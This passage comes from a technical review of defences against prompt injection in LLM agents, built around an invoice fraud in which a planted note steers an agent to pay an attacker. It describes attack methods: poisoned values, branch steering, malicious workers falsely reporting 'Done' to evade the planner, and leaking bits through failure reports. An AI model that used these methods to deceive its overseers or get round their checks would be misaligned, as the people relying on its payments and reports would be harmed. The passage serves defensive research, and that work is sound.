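Readers can't use these rows to rank the systems, because NeuroTaint's test counts any influence on a sensitive call, while the other two tests count successful attacks. In their survey, Wang, Zhang and colleagues list NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry among works without peer review, and advise extra caution about findings in this area. They also found that developers rarely report protecting their records against tampering. An attacker who can edit an agent's stored plan might also be able to edit the record of who wrote it.

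None of this would necessarily stop the attack on the accounts office. Sequeira and colleagues concede that their judge will not reliably catch a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in it. The record would be accurate, since the number did come from an invoice and the user did ask the agent to pay invoices. The company's protection is its rule that only a contact already on file may confirm an account, and the record is there to show that nobody followed that rule.

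### Finding the first bad step

After a failure, someone has to work out where it began. Researchers define the decisive error by a counterfactual: it is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed, if the steps before it stayed the same and the later ones could respond to the change. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, extend this to failures with several causes. Let τ be the recorded run and τ(*S* → *S*′) the run that would have followed if corrected steps *S*′ had replaced the steps in *S*. The decisive set is the smallest *S* for which

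*f*(τ(*S* → *S*′)) = *o*,

where *f* gives the final outcome of a run and *o* is the correct outcome.

In the corrupted invoice run, two steps each meet the condition. If the planner had not added X, nobody would have taken bank details from the notice. The real supplier would also have exposed the fraud if the supplier-records worker had called the number on file. X is selected under the definition because it came first. Repairs should start there, but the office should also find out why the bank check failed.

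Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well software can find this step. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and none of these runs is longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and are mostly much longer.

The benchmark's original methods show a model the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve it to narrow the search. *DeFA* retested these methods with three models from 2026, and the methods found the exact step in 14.7% to 37.5% of runs. FALAT and DeFA do better by tracing dependencies between steps.

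FALAT first has a model write down how the task should go, based on the task, the available agents and tools, and the failed answer. The model does not see the intermediate steps, so a coherent but mistaken log can't mislead it. FALAT then labels the links between suspicious steps. A step may continue an earlier error, introduce a new one, correct one, or produce a result that no later step uses. FALAT keeps up to three candidate steps, checks whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed, and compares the best candidate with the steps around it.

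DeFA uses the links it has recorded between steps to trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the correct table at step 12 but overlooked one film at step 16, so it gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

The table shows how often each method found the exact step. The totals for the first four rows are weighted averages of the two columns before them.

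| Method | Model | Short runs (126) | Long runs (58) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4.1 | 21.9% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Whole log at once | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% | 33% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 40% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 35% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Qwen3.5-plus | 58.7% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | Three models from 2026 | – | – | 48.9–52.7% |

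DuoTrace, in the fifth row, shortens the log for other methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer. They trained a small model on successful runs to pick out unusual steps, then kept the most unusual fifth of each failed run, plus the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. This improved the accuracy of all six methods they tried, and raised that of the best, CORRECT, from 41.9% to 50.0%. The filter may work less well on planted subgoals, because an attacker can write them to look like ordinary work.

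Methods have improved since 2025, but even the best one in the table misses more than two-thirds of the decisive steps in long runs. Results are better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which uses runs with known errors inserted into them. On its text tasks, DeFA found 76.3% to 80.3% of the errors. A model simply shown the whole log found about 70%, so inserted errors seem to be easier to find.

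An approximate answer is easier to get. DeFA came within three steps of the right one in about 70% of the Who&When runs, and for two of the three models, showing the model the whole log worked about as well. But a repair based on a near miss can leave some of the damage in place. Suppose a reviewer blames the payment (subgoal 5) instead of X. Only the report depends on the payment, so the reviewer would correct the report and try to recover the money, but leave the attacker's account in the register.

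A more basic difficulty in applying these methods to attacks is that they start from a run already known to have failed. FALAT even tells its model that the final answer was wrong. But the corrupted invoice run ends with a report that every payment went to a confirmed account, so nobody would investigate until the real supplier asked for its money.

### Repairing the invoice plan

Suppose the supplier complains two weeks later, and a reviewer traces the fault to X. Everything that depends on X is now suspect: the bank check, the payment, the register entry, the report, and the next month's run if it has already happened. Subgoals 1 to 3 do not depend on X, so the office can keep its list of matched invoices.

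The repairs have different deadlines:

1. **The payment.** Someone should ask the bank to recall it at once, because the attacker may move the money on. The company still owes the real supplier, whether or not the recall works.
2. **The register.** Someone must restore the supplier's old account and phone number before the next run, and delete the date of the false check.
3. **The report.** The user needs a corrected version that includes the result of the recall.

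The agent has to get the old phone number from a contract or from a copy of the register made before the attack. The current register lists the attacker's number, so an agent that relies on it while undoing the attack will call the attacker.

How much the office has to undo depends on how detailed the record is. The plan has one subgoal for all the payments, and it is downstream of X. If the record covers only subgoals, the office might have to question every payment that month. If it also links each payment to the source of its account number, the office can recall one payment and leave the others alone.

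Some effects will be missing from the plan's list of dependencies, so the office should also check any similar notices the agent accepted in the same run. A fresh worker should write the corrected report, because the documents worker may still have the attacker's note in its context. Any other system that copied the register needs the same correction.

### Compensating actions

Database researchers faced a similar problem with long transactions. A database can normally cancel an unfinished transaction as if it had never begun, but to do so it may have to keep other users away from the data until the end, which is impractical if the work takes hours. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the work into shorter transactions *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>n</sub>, each of which takes effect at once. Every transaction that might need undoing has a compensating transaction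 *C*<sub>i</sub>, which the developer writes in advance. If the work stops after step *j*, the system runs

*T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>j</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>,

undoing the finished steps in reverse order.

A compensating action can leave some effects of the original action in place. Cancelling a booking frees the seat, but someone else may already have seen a full flight and gone elsewhere. In the invoice plan, restoring the old register entry is a good compensation for subgoal 6 if nobody has used the false entry. A recall request is a poor one for subgoal 5, because the bank may not recover the money. If planted text has led the agent to email the register to an outsider, no compensating action exists.

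The saga design depends on the system being able to detect when the work has stopped and identify which steps to undo. A contaminated run may finish normally, and only some of its steps need undoing, so the office needs the provenance record to choose the compensations. Strict reverse order doesn't fit well either, because the office would correct the report first, before anyone knew whether the bank had recovered the money.

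An accounts office could still adopt the practice of choosing a compensating action for each tool before the agent may use it. For the register, the software could save the old entry with every change. These compensating actions should be fixed procedures, because an agent planning its own repair might still have the attacker's text in its context.

There is little evidence on how well agents can undo their own work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list tests of recovery among the open problems in their survey. Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying recorded runs, which shows whether it would have blocked an action but not what the agent would have done next. *DeFA* comes a little closer to testing recovery, with an experiment that turned its diagnoses into written lessons for later tasks. This raised accuracy on those tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points over the same procedure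 without the diagnoses, but the lessons do not undo the effects of earlier tasks.

The study of 95 failed runs and the trading experiments both suggest that, without help, agents tend to correct their next action and leave the original mistake in place. Neither study gave the agents a record of what depended on the mistake, so it is unclear how much one would help.

A person has to approve any step that nobody can reliably undo before the agent takes it. The office could require approval for any payment to a new account and any email that contains supplier data. It could also hold payments to new accounts for a day, while they are still easy to cancel. Approval is only useful if the person sees the provenance. A clerk who reads "pay the matched invoice to the confirmed account" will probably agree. The clerk has a much better chance of stopping the fraud if the request also shows that the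 account number came from a notice attached to the invoice, and that the agent confirmed it by calling a number in the same notice.

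## Keeping untrusted text from changing the plan

An accounts office's software can attach an integrity label to every value, recording how far the value's sources are trusted, and refuse any payment that depends on a value with too low a label. The office then doesn't have to rely on a clerk to notice where an account number came from. Some designs go further and keep outside text away from the planner. Both approaches stop many attacks, but they also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks.

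### Integrity labels

The theory dates from the 1970s. Denning (1976) gave each value a security class and let information flow only where the ordering of the classes allowed it. Biba (1977) set out two rules to protect trusted data from improper changes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applies these rules to agents. A model that reads untrusted data drops to that data's trust level and may not then authorise an action that requires more trust.

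A result is therefore only as trusted as its least trusted input. If *r* depends on *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>, its integrity is

*I*(*r*) = min(*I*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *I*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)).

In SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, a tool may run only if the combined trust label of its inputs meets that tool's minimum. If a step runs only under some condition, the data in that condition also count as inputs. Rewording text does not raise its label, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. An agent that keeps these labels in its memory can't turn a supplier's claim into an established fact by restating it.

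The table applies the rule to the invoice plan, with two levels of trust.

| | Clean plan | Corrupted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account | Trusted (from the register) | Untrusted (from the attached notice) |
| Amount | Untrusted (from the invoice) | Untrusted (from the invoice) |
| Decision to pay this invoice | Untrusted (depends on the invoice) | Untrusted (depends on the invoice) |
| Payment | Refused | Refused |

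The rule stops the fraud, but it also stops every legitimate payment, because paying an invoice requires acting on its contents. This is why SPA completed far fewer tasks with its labels switched on. About 53% of its runs ended when the software rejected the plan.

### Endorsement

The clean plan needs endorsement, a defined step that raises the trust given to untrusted data. The accounts office could define two such steps:

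- **Amounts.** The software looks for an unpaid purchase order with the same supplier, order number and amount. If it finds one, it endorses the decision to pay and takes the amount from the order.
- **Accounts.** The software accepts an account that matches the supplier's entry in the register. Any other account stays untrusted until someone confirms it through a contact already on file.

The clean payment now has a trusted amount, a trusted account and an endorsed decision, so it goes ahead. In the corrupted plan, the invoice may well match an order, but the account from the notice isn't in the register, and the software refuses a payment if even one input is untrusted. A supplier can still choose when to send an invoice and for which open order, but the money goes to the account on file, in an amount the company agreed to pay.

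Both steps should be ordinary code, because text in an invoice might change a language model's decision about whether the invoice matched. Both steps also depend on the register. In the corrupted run, subgoal 6 wrote the attacker's account to the register, and the software would have accepted that account the next month. Register updates therefore need the same protection as payments.

Some systems instead ask the user to endorse data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that an attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that users tire of approving requests.

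Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, make endorsement an explicit instruction in a programming language for agents, so a reviewer can find every place where a program raises trust. Their proofs also separate trust from secrecy, so endorsing an account number for a payment does not permit the agent to email it to a stranger. SPA has no endorsement yet, and Girrens and Wang suggest adding it to recover some of the lost tasks.

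### Writing the plan before reading anything

Labels catch a bad action just before it happens. A plan-first design prevents the corrupted subgoal from appearing in the first place, because the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside text. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
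2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from a document, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a set format.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags recording its sources and who may read it.
5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy for that tool.

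In the accounts office, the privileged model would write all seven subgoals before anyone opened an invoice. The quarantined model would then read the attacker's note, but the program would let it return only a supplier, an order number and an amount. Even if the note controlled that output, it could only make those values wrong. It could not add subgoal X or remove the bank check.

The tags are meant to catch wrong values, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks them. Suppose a plan sets approval to "not needed" and changes it to "needed" if an invoice exceeds £10,000. An attacker's invoice for £9,000 doesn't trigger the change, so "not needed" keeps its trusted label even though the attacker's figure decided it. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can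 reveal all of it.

### FIDES, SPA and PACE

Other designs make different choices about what the planner sees and when the software checks its work.

FIDES lets the planner keep choosing one step at a time. When an agent works this way, each tool result joins the conversation and can lower the conversation's label, so reading a single invoice could rule out any later payment. To avoid this, FIDES stores a result in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would lower the label (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a model inspect it and answer in a restricted format. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES can let very small answers, such as yes or no, past a policy because they carry little influence. The FIDES evaluation left that option off.

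SPA fixes the whole plan in advance, as CaMeL does, but writes it in a much smaller language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model read something, show something to the user, branch, and repeat. The software can therefore check every path through the plan before anything runs. A value set inside a branch can't be used outside it, which should avoid the approval problem above. The planner gets only one attempt per request, and the task ends if the check rejects the plan, so an attacker can't exploit repeated attempts.

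SPA also keeps results from one request to the next. When a user returns on Tuesday to pay Monday's invoice, the planner sees a description of the stored invoice but not its contents, which keep their original label. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests per task, later plans retrieved the stored results they needed in 89.9% of cases where those results existed.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read anything and change its plan as it works, but checks each tool call immediately before it runs. One check looks for a recorded path by which untrusted text or a secret could reach a harmful action. The other compares the call's concrete effects with a set of permissions. Software derives these permissions from the user's request, and nothing the model writes can create or widen them.

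The researchers tested a looser version of PACE than the one all their proofs cover. It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission check accepts it. When they tested the components separately on AgentDojo, the agent completed 76.8% of tasks without a defence, 13.6% with the path check alone, and 64.6% with the permission check alone. The permission check alone stopped every attack in that test, so most of the protection seems to come from comparing actions with what the user authorised.

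### Security and completed tasks

The table shows attack success and task completion before and after adding each defence. Li and colleagues reran CaMeL and FIDES, and their attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks. WASP is a benchmark of web tasks. The fourth row comes from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which generated new attack cases to supplement existing benchmarks.

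| Design | Test | Tester | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | Its developers | – → 0% | 84% → 77% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6-Luna | Li and colleagues | 100% → 36% | 74% → 57% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 48% → 0.3% | 63% → 35% |
| CaMeL | New cases | *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% → 2.5% | – → 27.5% |
| FIDES | WASP, GPT-5.6-Luna | Li and colleagues | 5% → 24% | 87% → 60% |
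| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-nano | Girrens and Wang | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6-Luna | Li and colleagues | 100% → 8% | 74% → 72% |

The 36% for CaMeL is surprising because *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls attacks that add actions outside the user's intent "structurally impossible" in this kind of design. The successful attacks may have changed values in the planned actions instead, or Li and colleagues may have run CaMeL with weak policies. The FIDES result is more surprising, since a defence should not make attacks more successful. The percentages fit 2 and 10 successes out of 42, so the set-up or the small sample may be responsible. The developers of a rival system did these reruns, so the results should count for less than those of a neutral test.

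Both figures in the SPA row are for plan-first agents, but only the agents in the second used labels. The labels prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. This is weak evidence against labels, because the attack in this test mostly plants instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. It hardly tests the poisoned values that labels are meant to stop.

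A simpler defence can also offer a better balance between security and completed tasks. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through while the agent completed 90% of tasks. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases, which would mean that three attacks succeeded against PromptArmor and one against CaMeL. That difference is too small to show which is safer, but the agent completed far more tasks with PromptArmor.

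PACE lost at most three points on any full benchmark, but on a subset of AgentDyn tasks that Li and colleagues used to test its components, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. They also wrote policies for each benchmark in advance, and a company would have to do the same for its own tools.

Some of the drop in completed tasks may come from how a system enforces its labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, with its checks on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

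### What a fixed plan leaves open

A fixed plan does not keep out poisoned values, such as an attacker's account number on an invoice. It also does not stop untrusted values from deciding which planned branch runs, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls "branch steering".

Policies on values work best when each tool has a clear meaning. A rule for "pay this account" is easy to write, but an agent that operates a computer by clicking is harder to control because, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out, the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

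Attackers can also put instructions in tool descriptions, which the planner reads even if it reads no documents. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner describes the tools it needs based only on the request, and software then matches them to real ones. This keeps hostile descriptions from the planner, but about three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching stage. The agent completed 14.1% of tasks without labels and 6.7% with them.

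Other tasks, such as working through a to-do list, can't be planned in advance at all. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents must adapt their plans to what they find. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that *AgentDyn* found CaMeL completed none of them with any model. In reruns by Li and colleagues, it completed at most 3.75%. A defence that completes no tasks will usually also show few successful attacks, so CaMeL's security score on AgentDyn means little.

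Fixed plans may not be the only cause of that failure. *AutoDojo* classifies only 12 of the 60 requests as leaving the choice of actions open, and says CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Missing policies could block a task even when the planner could have written out its steps in advance.

Finally, none of these designs helps if the labels are wrong from the start. Most treat the user's message as trusted, but a user may paste a supplier's email into it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also notes that the deployed form of FIDES treats data left unlabeled by mistake as trusted.

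### Permissions for each subgoal

An office can limit the damage from a corrupted subgoal by giving each worker only the tools its current subgoal needs. The documents worker could then read invoices but could not send email or make payments. In Kaer, the system by Mallick and colleagues, all tool calls pass through a gateway, which forwards a call only if it comes from the worker whose turn it is and the tool belongs to that worker's subgoal. The worker loses this permission when the subgoal ends.

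This would stop the documents worker from emailing the register to an outsider, but it wouldn't stop the payments worker from paying an attacker, because the gateway doesn't inspect the details of permitted calls. Progent, another system for limiting permissions, checks those details against rules but doesn't track where the details came from. A worker may also be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. In the Cline case, shared storage connected a modest sorting job to the publishing system.

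### Replanning from a fixed list of failures

A fixed plan is a problem when the purchasing system goes down, because the agent then needs a new one. In the corrupted invoice run, the attacker used a note to add subgoal X to the plan at this point.

ControlValve, an earlier defence, works out in advance which workers may act and in what order, and adds rules for the instructions they may receive. When a check fails, it chooses another worker within those limits, so it can't add a worker or step that nobody expected to need. Loosening the limits to cover every possibility would remove much of the protection, and rewriting them during the run would let untrusted outputs influence the rules.

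Kaer starts with a small plan and lets it grow, but restricts what a failing worker can tell the planner:

1. The worker reports one or more conditions from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found".
2. The planner receives a standard description of each condition and some suggested repairs. It also sees the user's request, the current plan and earlier repairs, but no outputs or text from workers.
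3. The planner writes a repair using seven operators.
4. The orchestrator checks the repaired plan against the policies and either adopts it or asks for another.

A worker can also write a progress report, but only that worker sees it, and only if it gets a second try at the same subgoal. Each task allows a limited number of repairs, so a worker cannot keep the system replanning forever.

| Operator | Effect | Part of the plan |
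|---|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subgoal again | None |
| Revise directive | Rewrites a subgoal's instructions | *U* |
| Rescope | Changes what a subgoal may use | Permissions |
| Reassign | Gives a subgoal to another worker | *g*, permissions |
| Insert | Adds a subgoal | *S* |
| Prune | Removes an unfinished subgoal | *S*, *E* |
| Rewire | Adds or removes a dependency | *E* |

When the purchasing system denies access, the first suggested fix is to revise the instructions to use another route or an archived copy. The planner can therefore choose to search the archive without reading any invoices, and the attacker's note cannot introduce subgoal X.

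A series of these operators could still build almost any plan for the remaining work, so the policy checks are still needed. Each subgoal may use only what its worker offers and what the user has permitted for the task, unless the user approves an exception. Its output may go only to workers on an approved list, and a later subgoal must use every output except the last.

None of these conditions requires any particular subgoal to stay in the plan. If the supplier-records worker were malicious, it could keep reporting that the instructions for the bank check were wrong. The last suggested repair for that condition is to remove the subgoal, and a planner that did so could still produce a plan that met every condition. An office that adopted Kaer would also need a rule that no payment may run without a bank check.

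### Testing Kaer

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark, Cintra, with 14 tasks that require replanning. In each task, the agents meet an obstacle not mentioned in the request, such as a broken document reader or a figure that appears only on a web page. The benchmark also has 14 attacker objectives, including dropping a worker from the plan, running a planted script and ending the task early. In every attack, the worker that reads files is malicious. The researchers ran each combination of system and model 70 times without an attack and 820 times with one.

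The table gives clean tasks completed, then attacks blocked. Magentic-One has no defence. "Kaer with free text" lets a failing worker explain the problem in its own words.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |
| Kaer with free text | 74.3% / 75.7% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 51.4% / 72.3% |
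| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |

On the two GPT models, Kaer blocked more attacks and completed more tasks than ControlValve. On DeepSeek, Kaer was barely more secure and completed fewer tasks. Its task completion rate was 13 to 43 percentage points lower than with no defence. The tests used only 14 different tasks, so results on a few of them can change these percentages a lot.

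Comparing the fixed list with free text isolates the list's effect. The list blocked more attacks on all three models. It lowered task completion by 10 points on two of them, but on GPT-5.6 Terra completion was slightly higher than with free text. Kaer completed the same eight tasks on both GPT models and rarely succeeded at the other six, most of which required a detail learned during the run. For example, a worker might discover that a revenue figure is on an investor web page, but it can't report that using any item on the list.

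ControlValve and Kaer also fail in different ways. On GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks that removed a needed worker succeeded 80% of the time against ControlValve and never against Kaer. ControlValve's rules examine instructions before a worker receives them, so they don't detect missing steps. But an attack in which a worker did nothing and reported "Done" succeeded in 34% of runs against Kaer and never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Preventing the planner from reading workers' outputs protects it from planted instructions but also hides evidence that a subgoal has failed.

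### False success

Kaer replans only after a reported failure, and no repair can change a finished subgoal or its output. If the supplier-records worker returns the attacker's account as confirmed, that result stays in the plan. A later worker that detects a contradiction can report it, and the planner can then add a subgoal to determine the account again, but the payment goes ahead if the contradiction is missed.

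Mallick and colleagues therefore tested an extra check, in which a language model decides whether each reported success fulfils the instructions. If it rejects the result, the planner again receives only items from the fixed list. The check raised the share of attacks blocked on the two GPT models from 86.6% (Sol) and 87.0% (Terra) to 96.8% on both.

Those starting figures are lower than the ones in the table because the attacker behaved differently. When the check was tested, the malicious worker always reported success. In the main test, it chose whether to report success or failure, but on Sol, always reporting success would have worked more often. So 86.6% is a better guide than 92.3% to how Kaer without the check would do against a competent attacker. The check runs on the same model as the planner, so the two may make the same mistakes.

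### How much a failure report can carry

Kaer's list has 13 conditions, and a worker can report 12 of them. (The gateway adds the last when a worker doesn't reply in time.) A worker can combine them freely but must report at least one, which gives

2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095

possible reports, or just under 12 bits per failure. Two characters of ordinary text can carry more than that. An eight-digit account number needs about 27 bits, so a worker would have to fail at least three times to send one, and the planner would have to know the code. The choice of when to fail adds a little more information.

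This limits how much a worker can tell the planner but not how much harm a report can do, since a single bit could lead the planner to drop the bank check. Mallick and colleagues describe a related attack on secrecy, in which a malicious worker repeatedly claims that an input is missing, and each repair may connect the worker to another worker's output. The policies limit which outputs the worker can receive, and the repair budget limits the number of attempts, but every repair looks like a reasonable response to an honest report.

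### Attackers who know the design

Most of these results also come from attacks not adapted to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites an earlier study of 12 defences that filter untrusted text or rely on the model to resist it. The original tests of most of these defences reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Defences that enforce rules outside the model have not faced a comparable independent test.

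*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a small test of Progent with a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. This worked only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The study comes from a company that develops agent-security tools and has not been peer reviewed.

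Li and colleagues ran their own adaptive search against PACE. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without the defence and on none with it, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4% with the defence. All 30 targets were actions outside the user's authority. An attacker can also cause harm through actions the user did authorise, as in the invoice fraud, but neither study tested that.
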